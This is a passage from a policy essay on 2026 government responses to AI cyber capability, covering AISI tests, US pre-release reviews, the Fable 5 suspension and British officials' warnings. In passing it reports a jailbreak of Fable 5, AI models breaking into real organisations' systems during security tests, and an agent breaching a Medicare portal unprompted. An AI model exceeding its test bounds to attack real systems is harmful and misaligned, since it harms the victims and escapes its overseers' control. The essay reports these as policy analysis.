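The simulations were also easier to attack than many real networks. AISI gave the model access to the network at the start, nobody was defending it, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it was inside, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against good defences. A rural hospital with one computer technician may have a weakly defended network much like the simulated ones.

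AISI also tracks the length of tasks that models can do, measured by the time a human expert would need. Claude Sonnet 4.5 could do 16-minute tasks with 80 per cent reliability. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 it revised the figure to 4.7 months. Over a year, 16 minutes would grow to about 45 at the slower rate and about 94 at the faster one.

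Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did much better than either rate predicted, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. AISI could not say by how much, because its tests had become too easy to find Mythos Preview's limit. Only six of the tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. AISI did not know whether the two models marked the start of a faster trend or a one-time jump.

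### Who could use it

Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to 11 large organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 others that build or maintain important software. It offered up to $100 million of free use. On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, some of them in power, water and health care. The company estimated, without explaining how, that a major attack on most of these partners could affect more than 100 million people, which would be a catastrophe for critical infrastructure.

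No law required Anthropic to hold the model back, so this was self-regulation of the kind Easterly had asked for in 2023. But because the model could be used for defence as well as attack, restricting it also kept it from many defenders. Anthropic expected that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would need such tools, but only about 200 organisations were due to have this one. The restriction also meant that a private company was deciding whose software to check first.

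This gave defenders only a short head start. Anthropic expected many other developers to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months and thought they might release them without safeguards. GPT-5.5 had already finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, as many as the first version of Mythos Preview.

### CAISI's testing agreements

The US government already had a way to examine models before their release. On 5 May CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*.

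The new agreements cover tests before and after release, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026). Developers may also hand over a version of a model with its safeguards reduced or removed. If a model refuses to help with an attack, testers learn that the safeguard worked, but not what a thief could do with the model after removing it.

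CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments by then, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026). Earlier tests had found ways around Anthropic's safeguards, which the company then fixed. Government testing has a clear advantage over the White House promises of July 2023, because testers can examine the model itself, while Wang and colleagues could check only what companies chose to publish. SecureWorld wrote that every major American lab now took part, but Meta was not among the five companies it named.

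CAISI's position was weak. It had no permanent basis in law and could not stop a company from releasing a model that did badly in its tests. The administration also pushed out its new director, Collin Burns, after four days because White House officials were concerned about his ties to Anthropic, his former employer. Chris Fall replaced him.

### The order of 2 June, step by step

The day before CAISI announced its agreements, the *New York Times* reported that the administration was considering compulsory reviews. An early draft of the President's order gave the government up to 90 days to review each model. Trump shelved the draft in May over concerns that it would stifle innovation. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) cites media reports that David Sacks, who had left his post as White House AI adviser in March, persuaded the President to wait. Sacks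 dropped his opposition once the limit fell to 30 days.

In the text that the White House published on 2 June, a developer with a promising new model would go through four steps:

1. The developer asks the government whether the model, which may still be in development, counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. Officials run classified tests of its cyber abilities. The NSA's director decides whether it passes the threshold, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the President's science adviser, CISA's director and others.
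3. If the model is covered, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before any other trusted partner receives it.
4. The developer and the government together choose those partners, for example a bank or a maker of hospital software, which can then use the model to look for flaws in their own systems.

The developer can decline at every step. The order counts the 30 days back from the release to trusted partners, though press reports often described them as a wait before public release. The order sets no time between the two releases. It also has no provision for bad test results, or for the 30 days running out before officials have finished.

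"Benchmarking" means giving each model the same tests and comparing its score with a threshold. Secrecy prevents developers from training their models on the tests and attackers from learning which abilities worry the NSA. But it also means that a developer cannot tell in advance whether its model will be covered, and outsiders cannot judge whether the threshold is sensible or whether officials apply it equally to rival companies. The order lets officials share their assessments with developers "as appropriate".

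AISI's experience points to two practical problems. Models may soon pass even the hardest tests, as Mythos Preview did, so the NSA will have to keep writing new ones. Test results may also become outdated, since the newer version of Mythos Preview completed a simulation that the older one had failed. If a developer gives the government a model in June and keeps training it until September, the June results may understate the abilities of the version customers receive, and the order does not address this.

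CAISI had been testing frontier models before their release for some time, although Ropes & Gray called the order the administration's first direct engagement with such testing. The order was new in putting the NSA in charge of a classified version. It does not mention CAISI by name, but it lists the head of NIST, CAISI's parent, among the people to consult.

The order also created a clearinghouse for software flaws, under the Treasury with the NSA and CISA. If five companies use models to scan the same free program, maintained by two volunteers, and each reports the same 40 flaws, the volunteers receive 200 reports and may miss the most important one. A clearinghouse can divide up the scanning, discard duplicates, confirm which flaws are real and decide which to patch first. This addresses the bottleneck Anthropic had reported.

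Companies join the clearinghouse voluntarily, and they may hesitate to hand over a list of unpatched flaws. The NSA breaks into foreign computers as well as defending American ones, and the order does not specify whether the agency may keep a reported flaw secret for its own use. The Brennan Center doubted that the Treasury had the expertise to lead. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, a group that works with the security industry, listed other unanswered questions, including who would take part and how officials would choose trusted partners.

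### CISA's directive to federal agencies

The order also required CISA to issue binding directives within 30 days. On 3 June, the day after Trump signed it, acting director Nick Andersen announced at a conference in Baltimore that directives on fixing software flaws were coming. According to AFCEA's *CISA To Roll Out Several Initiatives in the Coming Days* (2026), he told the audience that "should the worst happen" they would have to explain to Americans why they had not done more to protect them. By "the worst" he meant cyberattacks, physical damage and failing emergency communications, all dangers to critical infrastructure. AFCEA does not report him mentioning any wider danger from AI.

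The directive followed on 10 June. It requires federal agencies to consider whether a software flaw affects a system exposed to the internet, whether attackers are already using the flaw, whether they can fully automate the attack, and whether it would give them control of the system. If all four are true, the agency has three days to fix the flaw and must also check whether anyone has already broken in, CyberScoop reported. Agencies have 180 days, until 7 December, to start meeting the directive's deadlines.

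CISA (2026) gave AI as one reason for the short deadline. In the water utility example, such a deadline would target the longest delay, the wait to install the patch. But the directive does not bind water utilities or federal contractors. *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that agencies must instead review their contracts with the companies that run systems for them.

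Within nine days, the government had ordered its own departments to fix the worst flaws within three days and had invited AI developers to cooperate. The difference is due more to CISA's legal powers than to anyone's view of the danger. Andersen's directive makes defenders faster but does not slow the arrival of models that help attackers.

### The export-control action of 12 June

In the same week as the directive, Anthropic released two new models. It offered Fable 5 to everyone and Mythos 5 only to Glasswing partners, according to The Tech Outlook's *Anthropic suspends access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 was the public version of Mythos, with safeguards against misuse for hacking. Ten days before the government acted, Anthropic had written that it had not yet built safeguards strong enough to release Mythos-level abilities generally, and that to its knowledge no other developer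 had either. It now said that Fable 5's safeguards were substantially more effective than those of any earlier model.

On Friday 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either model. The order relied on export controls, the laws that restrict the sale of sensitive technology abroad. It covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. To be sure of complying, the company switched both models off for all customers that evening.

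The government's letter gave no details of its concern. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it believed officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. The company said it had reviewed a demonstration in which Fable 5 identified a few minor flaws that were already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. It added that probably no developer could prevent every jailbreak, so applying the same standard to every developer would stop nearly all new releases.

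This account comes only from Anthropic, which had a product to defend. A jailbreak that produced only minor flaws in one demonstration might produce serious ones for a more persistent user, and that possibility is more worrying in a very capable model. But the government did not publish that argument or any other, so outsiders could not judge whether the danger justified the ban. Anthropic did not dispute that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but it wanted Congress to create that power by law, with a fair and transparent process based on technical facts.

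The ban lasted 19 days. Anthropic restored both models on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026).

### Why critics called it licensing

OpenAI then released GPT-5.6 on 26 June, but only to a small group of trusted partners whose names it had shared with the government. Sam Altman wrote that this was "bad news" and that the company had changed its plans at the government's request. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reported that OpenAI did not think such a process should become "the long-term default". On 8 July, according to Axios, the administration gave OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch.

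The June order did not require OpenAI to wait those 12 days, but OpenAI had just seen the government shut down a rival's products without warning. That ban lasted 19 days, only a week longer than OpenAI's wait, but nobody knew on 12 June how long it would last. A company deciding whether to refuse an official request has to consider that a ban might last for months.

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argued that these events showed the framework was "voluntary" in name only. It conceded that no single step amounted to licensing and that the action against Anthropic might have been legitimate, but objected that one president could secretly decide which companies release which models, and to whom. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, took the same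 view of the order and added that nobody, including the administration, knew the requirements for approval. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the result the worst version of a licensing regime because it was arbitrary and came after release.

The ban is legally compatible with the order's clause on licensing because another clause preserves all of agencies' existing powers, including export controls, though the Center for American Progress called the ban a stark contradiction of the licensing clause. Just Security argued that, without a statute authorising them, the President could not have created compulsory licences by order anyway.

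The critics are right about the effect on companies, because a developer planning a launch in July 2026 had good reason to ask the government first and wait for an answer. But "licensing" makes the arrangement sound more orderly than it was. The operator of a nuclear power station can read the conditions for a licence, apply, and challenge a refusal in court. AI developers had no published conditions to meet. They faced something closer to an occasional veto, which gives a careful company little help in working out how to be safe enough.

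Publishing the framework could have settled some of this. The order set a 1 August deadline for the framework. On 3 August, SiliconANGLE's *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework* (2026) reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director was about to show a draft to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. The administration reportedly finished the framework that month and declined to publish it. In September it added voluntary commitments, called the White House accord.

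### Anne Keast-Butler's lecture

British officials could not order an American company to withdraw a model, and in these months they spoke mainly to potential victims. GCHQ's director, Anne Keast-Butler, gave the agency's first annual lecture at Bletchley Park on 27 May. ThePrint's *Russia scaling up ‘hybrid activity’ against Europe, from seabed to cyberspace* (2026) carries the full text. She said that frontier AI was "rapidly unearthing fault lines" in technologies that society relies on every day. She asked businesses to act immediately and wanted people to make cybersecurity "ten times more urgent".

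She also called AI "an unstoppable force with great opportunity" and said it carried risks. She did not ask developers to slow down, which would be pointless if AI were literally unstoppable. She came near the subject of losing control only when she observed that AI was gaining autonomy and said that everyone had "an intergenerational duty to harness and secure it for good". She did not say that loss of control could happen, and the harms she named were to national security, the economy and the country's way of life. Her starkest warning, that the risk of miscalculation was as high as she had ever seen it, was about relations between states.

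Keast-Butler said GCHQ was building frontier AI into its operations to translate languages and search large amounts of data, and that it had new partnerships with AI labs. GCHQ had also drawn up a plan for a national defence system in which AI agents would respond to attacks at machine speed. Officials expected the system to work within five years, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *GCHQ Chief Urges Action as AI Reshapes Cyber Threats*. Jon Abbott, who runs the security company ThreatAware, found five years startlingly slow. AISI's figures support his view, since a capability that doubles every 4.7 months would double more than 12 times in five years, though the trend can't be relied on to hold that long.

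### The Five Eyes statement

On 22 June six officials published a joint statement, *The AI shift in cyber risk: why leaders must act now*. They were:

- Stephanie Crowe, head of the Australian Cyber Security Centre;
- Rajiv Gupta, head of the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security;
- Catriona Robinson, head of New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre;
- Richard Horne, chief executive of the UK's NCSC;
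- Nick Andersen, acting director of CISA;
- David Imbordino, head of the NSA's cybersecurity directorate.

The Five Eyes cyber security agencies (2026) predicted that frontier models would exceed the industry's expectations and transform both attack and defence. "The timeline is not years, it is months," the six leaders wrote. They also wrote that assumptions about cyber risk can become outdated "in months, not years".

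The leaders wrote that adversaries were already using AI to move faster, and they forecast how soon models would exceed what people had planned for. A company that reviews its defences every two years, for example, would be relying on an assessment made before Mythos Preview existed. Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026) instead took the warning as a forecast of when attacks would begin.

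The statement cites no test results or other evidence for the timeline, names no model and describes no attack. The best public support is AISI's finding that the length of cyber tasks models can complete has doubled "on the order of months, not years". AISI was describing past results in controlled tests, and it warned that these do not show how the models would perform against real, defended systems. The leaders may have had better secret evidence, which readers outside government cannot check. Robinson said that her agency was using frontier models and working with their providers, according to NCSC NZ's *Leaders of Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Call to Action*. The NCSC has also made a more specific forecast, for attacks on old infrastructure technology by 2028.

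The leaders addressed boards and executives, and acknowledged that their advice was not new. They asked organisations to:

- disconnect systems that do not need to be online;
- install patches faster;
- replace old software that its maker no longer supports;
- limit who can reach critical systems, and check their identity properly;
- rehearse what to do after a break-in.

They also wanted defenders to use AI, for instance to find flaws earlier and to notice unusual behaviour on a network.

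The advice is familiar but useful, because disconnecting equipment from the internet works even against flaws that nobody has discovered yet, including those that next year's models will find. If the water utility in the earlier example had already taken its pumps offline, an attacker with a perfect exploit would first have to find another way in. Disconnecting the pumps also costs money and is less convenient, because engineers can no longer adjust them from home. This is partly why so many organisations have ignored the advice for years.

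### What the leaders did not ask of AI developers

The full text contains no request addressed specifically to AI developers. The leaders called on "leaders across industry – including vendors" to act, and wrote that secure by design must become standard practice. An AI company is a vendor, so it could reasonably read both remarks as applying to its products. But the leaders did not ask companies to test models before release, protect model weights, restrict who can use the models or slow down. In November 2023, the same agencies had endorsed guidelines that called on developers to do the first two.

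The worst outcome the statement describes is a breach that grows into "major operational and financial crises" for an organisation, well short of a national catastrophe. The only danger it mentions within AI systems is that new and unknown vulnerabilities will emerge as the systems evolve. It does not mention loss of control, extinction or biological weapons.

The Five Eyes warning is silent on loss of control partly because of its intended readers. The director of a supermarket chain can deal with old software but not with the risk of extinction. The signatories' positions probably mattered too. All six had to agree on the wording, and two worked for an administration that opposed new rules for AI developers and had just used export controls against one developer. The silence does not show that any of the six thought loss of control impossible.

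Five weeks later, at the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that some of its newest models had broken into the systems of three organisations during security tests. SiliconANGLE reported that Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but had connected them to the internet by mistake. The accident was contained and fell far short of a permanent loss of control, but it was a cyberattack without a human attacker, a possibility the six leaders had not mentioned.

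## September to December 2026: British officials on attackers, defenders and infrastructure

Anthropic's models broke into real systems during security tests in the summer of 2026. Models from Google, OpenAI and Meta did too, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed login details, according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026). That autumn, officials at Britain's NCSC tried to work out whether AI would help attackers or defenders more.

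### Why defenders cannot let AI act as freely

On 21 September, the NCSC published *One does not simply defend agentically* by Dave Chismon, its chief technology officer for architecture. "Agentic" describes AI that takes actions itself instead of only answering questions. Chismon started from security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that attackers' problems are technical and defenders' problems are political.

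Attackers can easily tell whether an exploit worked, so an AI agent can try one, check the result and try again without asking anyone. Defenders rarely get such a clear signal. If a hospital adds a firewall rule and nobody breaks into its network that month, the rule may have stopped an attack, or nobody may have tried.

Defenders also have to experiment on the systems they are protecting. A faulty patch can cut off staff working from home, and a badly written firewall rule can stop a company taking payments. Chismon wrote that some board members would see little difference between an attack that took down their IT and a botched defence that did the same, "except that the board can’t shout at an attacker over the phone". He concluded that a person has to weigh each action and answer for it.

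Suppose an attacker's agent tries to break into 1,000 companies and succeeds at ten. The attacker loses almost nothing from the 990 failures. Now suppose a defender's agent takes 1,000 actions on one company's network and gets ten wrong. Each of those mistakes may cause an outage. An agent that works 99 per cent of the time may therefore be too dangerous for a hospital, even though a criminal can find one that works 1 per cent of the time very useful.

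The argument fits some attackers better than others. A criminal who will take any victim can tolerate clumsy failures, but a spy who wants to stay inside a ministry's network for years can lose that access by setting off one alarm, so the spy has to supervise an AI agent closely too.

Some defensive work also has a clear measure of success. A software maker can run an exploit against a copy of its own program, write a patch and run the exploit again. This helps explain why software makers found and fixed so many flaws with AI in 2026. Chismon's argument applies more to the next stage, when an organisation must install the patch on a system in use.

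### What would narrow the gap

Chismon advised organisations to begin with low-risk uses, such as having AI summarise threat reports for human analysts. For anything riskier, he offered five criteria: the action's reach, impact, predictability and reversibility, and the criticality of what it affects.

For example, an agent that moves a suspicious email out of someone's inbox affects one person, who can restore it with a click. Patching the server that handles a hospital's prescriptions affects every ward, may have unforeseen side effects, and could take hours to undo. The hospital could reasonably automate the first action now and leave the second to a person.

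The criteria also suggest ways to make more actions safe to automate. If the hospital keeps a copy of its prescription system, an agent can try the patch there first, which makes the result on the real system more predictable. Software that can quickly restore the previous version makes a mistake easier to reverse. Both improvements cost money, but they don't require a better AI model.

Chismon acknowledged that nobody had yet made autonomous defence safe enough to rely on. The NCSC planned to publish a research agenda on the problem. He told organisations to keep improving their security "the traditional way" rather than wait for the results.

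The NCSC's annual review, published six weeks later, was more hopeful. According to Martin, the agency expected the "structural advantage" to stay with defenders because they control the systems under attack. They can monitor a network, change it and decide what counts as normal behaviour on it. The two positions are compatible, since Chismon described what defenders can safely automate now and the review described an advantage they could have. The NCSC warned that defenders would need investment and discipline to realise it.

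The government has put money into testing the hopeful view. It allocated £60 million to the first phase of Cyber Shield, a network of AI agents that security companies and open-source developers will build on a platform run by the NCSC. Another £70 million will fund a centre that uses AI to look for flaws across infrastructure and the wider economy. An earlier project, DROMOS, began as a four-week pilot and went on to find hundreds of potential security problems in live government systems.

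By Chismon's reasoning, finding flaws is the easier part because a person can check each flaw before anyone acts on it. Cyber Shield's first phase will also block attacks, and an agent that blocks the wrong traffic could lock doctors out of a hospital's systems.

### Richard Horne and "tech on the cheap"

Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, launched its annual review on 3 November. In his speech, he warned of "a real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in cyber incidents in the coming months (Horne, 2026, *Richard Horne's speech at the NCSC Annual Review 2026 launch*).

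He said the danger came from weaknesses that organisations had tolerated for too long and that attackers could now find and exploit on a huge scale. AI had not created new ways to attack, he said. He blamed decades of "doing tech on the cheap", meaning running unsupported systems and delaying upgrades to save money. The review added that even state-linked hackers often used flaws that already had a patch.

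The word "tolerated" describes only some of the flaws. A company that leaves a patch uninstalled for six months has tolerated a weakness, but nobody knew about the 27-year-old flaw that Claude Mythos Preview found in OpenBSD, so nobody had tolerated it. Prompt patching protects against known flaws, while unknown ones call for precautions such as taking equipment off the internet.

Horne put more of the blame on the organisations that run software than Easterly, who blamed vendors. But the NCSC also holds vendors responsible. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, wrote in 2025 that the industry knew how to build secure products but didn't have enough commercial incentive to do so.

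Horne said executives who failed to act would have to explain themselves "when food isn’t on shelves, lights aren’t on". On the night of 11 October, attackers had sabotaged refrigeration controllers in more than 700 large French shops, causing fires and ruining food worth tens of millions of euros. *CTO at NCSC Summary* (Whitehouse, 2026) quotes a French government statement blaming Iran. That passage does not mention AI, so the attack is evidence that infrastructure was fragile, but not that AI had made it more fragile.

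### What the NCSC meant by "highly likely"

The annual review's main forecast was that a ransomware attack on Britain's critical infrastructure was "highly likely" to involve AI-powered malware by 2028. The NCSC's press release, *Cyber chief*, left out the probability, and its headline described the UK as "facing AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years".

In NCSC assessments "highly likely" has a fixed meaning. British intelligence analysts share a scale, the PHIA probability yardstick, which takes its name from the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, who sets standards for their work:

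| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | 5% or less |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely, or probable | 55–75% |
| Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95% or more |

The forecast gives an 80 to 90 per cent chance of such an attack within two years, which leaves a 10 to 20 per cent chance that none happens. If the risk is the same every month, the chance of an attack in the first year is about 55 to 68 per cent, so the NCSC should think an attack by November 2027 more likely than not.

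A single attack of any size would make the forecast true. Criminals already attack essential services with ransomware, including the 2024 attack on Synnovis that disrupted London hospitals, so the main uncertainty is whether AI will power the malware. If AI-powered malware includes any malicious program written with a model's help, the forecast is easy to meet. A program that queries a model while it runs, and changes its behaviour to avoid detection, would be a greater change. Under either definition, "highly likely" does not refer to a catastrophe, such as many hospitals failing at once.

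In June, Horne had said attackers would "likely" use AI by 2028 to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*. The later "highly likely" referred to a single attack, which is easier to achieve than exploitation at scale, so the change in wording does not show that the NCSC had become more worried.

Horne also said that China "highly likely has the intent" to use AI against Britain's infrastructure and was best placed to do it, according to The Straits Times' *UK must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* (2026). Here the NCSC's 80 to 90 per cent confidence applies to China's intent, and a government can prepare such an attack for use in a war without ever carrying it out. China has repeatedly denied similar accusations.

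### Record patching and the first wave of agent attacks

Horne cited recent patches as evidence that AI was changing cybersecurity. Large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, he said, and the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand in a month. Microsoft had released patches for more than 1,400 flaws in mid-October. Whitehouse welcomed the patching as a benefit of what he called the "forced correction", in which AI exposes old weaknesses and makes people deal with them.

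Experts had not seen a matching rise in attacks. Defenders may have found many of the flaws first, which would be encouraging. But attackers may not have needed new flaws because so many organisations had not fixed the old ones, or some break-ins may not yet have come to light. It is impossible to tell from patch counts alone, because they measure how hard people are looking for flaws, not how many attackers know about them.

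Reports of attacks by AI agents grew during November. On 14 November Whitehouse described fast, large-scale but unsophisticated agent activity as "the new normal", and a week later he wrote that it was continuing. The NCSC then published advice on "agentic offensive frameworks", software that lets a model choose targets, run hacking tools and act on the results with little human direction.

The NCSC's advice, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, drew on real incidents, and Whitehouse quoted its account of them on 28 November. Agents had tried to break into the internet-facing systems of several organisations in quick succession. Some services went down, and in some cases the attackers gained a foothold from which agents or people could go further. The weaknesses were familiar and the tools were common, but the attacks were faster, more persistent and cheaper than before.

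These incidents update Horne's account from the start of the month and support his claim that the danger came from old flaws. But without a count, they do not show how much attacks rose overall.

They also show a limit to what frontier developers' promises can achieve. The NCSC said the attackers used "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". Anyone can download an open model's weights, and the resellers sell unauthorised access to commercial models. A developer can make reselling harder by checking who its customers are and watching for suspicious use. But it cannot recall copies of a model once it has published the weights, and an American company's promise to restrict its best model does not stop attackers from using a weaker one that is already good enough.

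### How the NCSC's earlier forecasts turned out

The NCSC has published three assessments of what AI will do for attackers. *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, published in January 2024, looked about two years ahead. *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* followed in May 2025, and *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, published in autumn 2026, covers the period to 2028. Enough time has passed to check parts of the first two.

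| Date | Forecast | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | AI will almost certainly increase the volume and impact of attacks within two years | Hard to test |
| January 2024 | More advanced uses are unlikely before 2025 | Held, on public evidence |
| May 2025 | AI's most significant effect will highly likely come from finding and exploiting software flaws | Held |
| May 2025 | AI hacking tools will highly likely spread to more states and other groups | Held |
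| May 2025 | Fully automated, advanced attacks are unlikely to 2027 | Overtaken in tests, less clear in real attacks |
| May 2025 | There is a remote chance of universal access to AI for cyber defence by 2027 | On course to hold |

The first forecast is hard to test because nobody knows how many attacks there would have been without AI. The second was correct, perhaps narrowly, because no model could solve AISI's expert-level puzzles before April 2025.

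In 2024 the NCSC expected AI to help attackers mainly with deception, for example by removing the spelling mistakes that give away a fraudulent email. It expected AI to give skilled attackers minimal help with "lateral movement" (moving from one computer to others on the same network) and novices none. It also thought advanced uses would depend on high-quality data about exploits, which few groups had.

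By May 2025 the NCSC had shifted its attention from deception to software flaws, a change that proved justified when Mythos Preview appeared a year later. Mythos Preview was a general-purpose model, which suggests that specialised data mattered less than the NCSC had thought. In AISI's tests, the model also moved through a whole simulated company network. But the 2024 assessment had expired by then. It had also assumed no breakthrough in transformative AI, and had warned readers to keep that assumption under review.

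The most important forecast that now looks doubtful is the NCSC's view that advanced attacks would not be fully automated because skilled attackers would "need to remain in the loop". In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-backed group had used its model for most of the work in a spying campaign, though people still made the main decisions, as the NCSC had expected. Five months later Mythos Preview completed a 32-step simulated attack on its own. The agent attacks of November 2026 were also heavily automated, but they were too unsophisticated for the forecast to cover.

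Even a clear example would not prove that the NCSC had been wrong to say "unlikely", because the word means a 25 to 35 per cent chance. But an organisation that took the forecast as a reason to wait would have been poorly prepared by April 2026. The NCSC also wrote in the same assessment that "Technical surprise is likely", which was better advice for planning.

The NCSC correctly predicted the direction of change but somewhat underestimated its pace. It expected AI to improve existing methods, and Horne repeated the point in November. *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), a chapter of the new review, says AI is "unlikely to fundamentally change" attackers' goals but is highly likely to make them faster and more efficient. One underestimate is weak evidence that the next forecast will also be too slow, and the NCSC may have already corrected for it. Still, an infrastructure operator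 would be unwise to assume it has until 2028 to prepare.

### Peter Haigh on a "step change"

On 1 December, four weeks after Horne's speech, Peter Haigh told organisations in the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* that their plans were probably out of date.

Haigh was responding to new results from AISI. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, two models had solved Zero Energy, the hardest simulated network the institute had built, and the NCSC called this "a significant step up in cyber capability". AISI had planted no flaw in the network for the models to find. One of the models broke in on every run, according to fromIT's *An AI model hacked a hardened test network*.

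The absence of a planted flaw matters because test designers usually leave at least one way in so that the exercise has a solution. A model that recognises it is being tested therefore has good reason to keep searching. Without a planted flaw, it has to find something the designers missed, which is much closer to what a real attacker does.

The network was also hardened to make it difficult to attack. In April AISI had concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it was inside. The spring tests therefore left open the possibility that good defences might be enough to stop a model, and the new results make that less likely. They do not show how often a model would succeed against a real company whose staff notice an intrusion and respond to it.

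The NCSC concluded that a risk analysis from 2025 or earlier was likely out of date, which would include any that relied on its own assessment of May 2025. It wanted organisations to expose fewer systems to the internet and to install patches within hours. fromIT noted that only the speed was new advice. Patching that quickly runs into the difficulty that Chismon described, because an organisation has less time to find out whether the patch will break something.

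### What the NCSC wants from AI developers

Horne, Chismon and Haigh mainly addressed organisations that run computer systems. The NCSC's requests to AI developers, such as testing models and protecting weights, are mostly in the voluntary guidelines of November 2023 and code of practice of January 2025.

In its May 2025 assessment, the NCSC wrote that developers rushing to lead the market might put an early release ahead of security. Easterly gave much the same reason for distrusting self-policing. The NCSC used this reason to support a narrower concern, that attackers would compromise badly secured AI systems, and did not discuss what should compel developers to take more care.

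The agency has not clearly taken a side on whether rules for frontier models should be voluntary or binding. It has come closer to taking one on ordinary software. In 2025 it called for a "strategic policy agenda" after efforts to deal with insecure technology had stalled, and Whitehouse's remark about weak incentives implies that the market will not solve the problem alone. Jonathon Ellison, its director of national resilience, had also backed stronger powers for the regulators of essential services. Officials with these views might well favour binding rules for AI developers too, but that is an inference.

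### The ministers' October pledges

Ministers were more willing to talk about law. In October, Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, promised, "We will use every power at our disposal. We will legislate wherever necessary." He added that the government would also rely on British science and institutions, according to Woollacott (2026), in *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*.

Narayan called it "likely, if not inevitable" that Britain would suffer a major cyberattack like a recent one on Australian health systems, in which an OpenAI agent broke into a Medicare portal without being sent by a hostile government or criminal. "Likely" and "inevitable" are far apart on the probability scale that intelligence analysts use, so this was a political warning, not an NCSC forecast. Narayan was warning about AI systems that do harm through their own actions, which is closer to loss of control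 than anything in Horne's account of neglected software.

The measures were mostly plans to consider further action. The government said it would look at stronger legal protections and at how to identify serious AI incidents and near misses. It also planned to extend two pilot schemes in which frontier models had helped to find and fix more than 1,000 flaws in government systems. The NCSC was one of the bodies that issued the press release announcing the package, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). Its involvement shows that it supported government policy in public, but not what it had advised in private.

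The phrase "wherever necessary" in Narayan's pledge lets ministers decide when a law is needed, with no test or deadline. The closest bill was the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which had reached the House of Lords, but it does not cover frontier models as such. A separate plan in the autumn budget, to consult on making technology companies liable for breaches caused by insecure products, could go further. Easterly had proposed a similar idea in the United States, and it is unclear whether either proposal would cover AI developers.

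### The MI6 chief's warning

Blaise Metreweli gave the strongest British warning of these months. She heads MI6, the foreign intelligence service, which does not defend British networks. On 5 December she told the Doha Forum, an international conference in Qatar, that MI6 was tracking "emerging, potentially catastrophic risks", according to ABC News' *British spy chief warns of AI peril and cyber disruption ahead* (2026).

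She meant that rogue actors might use AI to develop chemical, biological or autonomous weapons, to attack critical infrastructure, or to break the cryptography on which the world economy depends. All of these catastrophic risks involve malice. MI6 is better placed than the NCSC to judge some of them, because its work is to find out what people abroad intend to do.

Metreweli then said that "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems build better AI systems that in turn build better ones, was "imminent". She said the world needed mechanisms to stop capabilities from growing "beyond our ability to oversee or control them". ABC News does not quote her as saying that a loss of control would be permanent, which would make it an existential risk, and it reports no evidence or date for her claim that self-improvement is imminent. This part of the speech went much further than Anne Keast-Butler's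 lecture in May, which had mentioned AI's growing autonomy only briefly.

Metreweli asked developers to open their laboratories and technologies to testing, and to keep people involved in all key decisions, without waiting for a law. Andy Burnham, the prime minister, had warned that week that AI might develop beyond human control, and King Charles had gathered industry executives to unveil principles for responsible development. Metreweli said both men recognised that regulation would lag behind the technology, and that containing the threats "requires us not to wait to be compelled".

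Easterly reasoned the same way in May 2023, but she saw self-regulation as a stopgap. If regulation always lags behind an exponential technology, as Metreweli suggested, developers would need to keep restraining themselves even after the first laws had passed, with no obvious end.

Metreweli also gave a reason why restraint by willing companies would not be enough: "A model released anywhere can pose a risk everywhere." If ten developers open their models to testing, an eleventh that refuses can still release a model that helps someone make a biological weapon. She looked to governments to address this, and said Britain would use its presidency of the G20, the group of large economies, to seek a global agreement.

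## September to December 2026: American officials defend a voluntary approach

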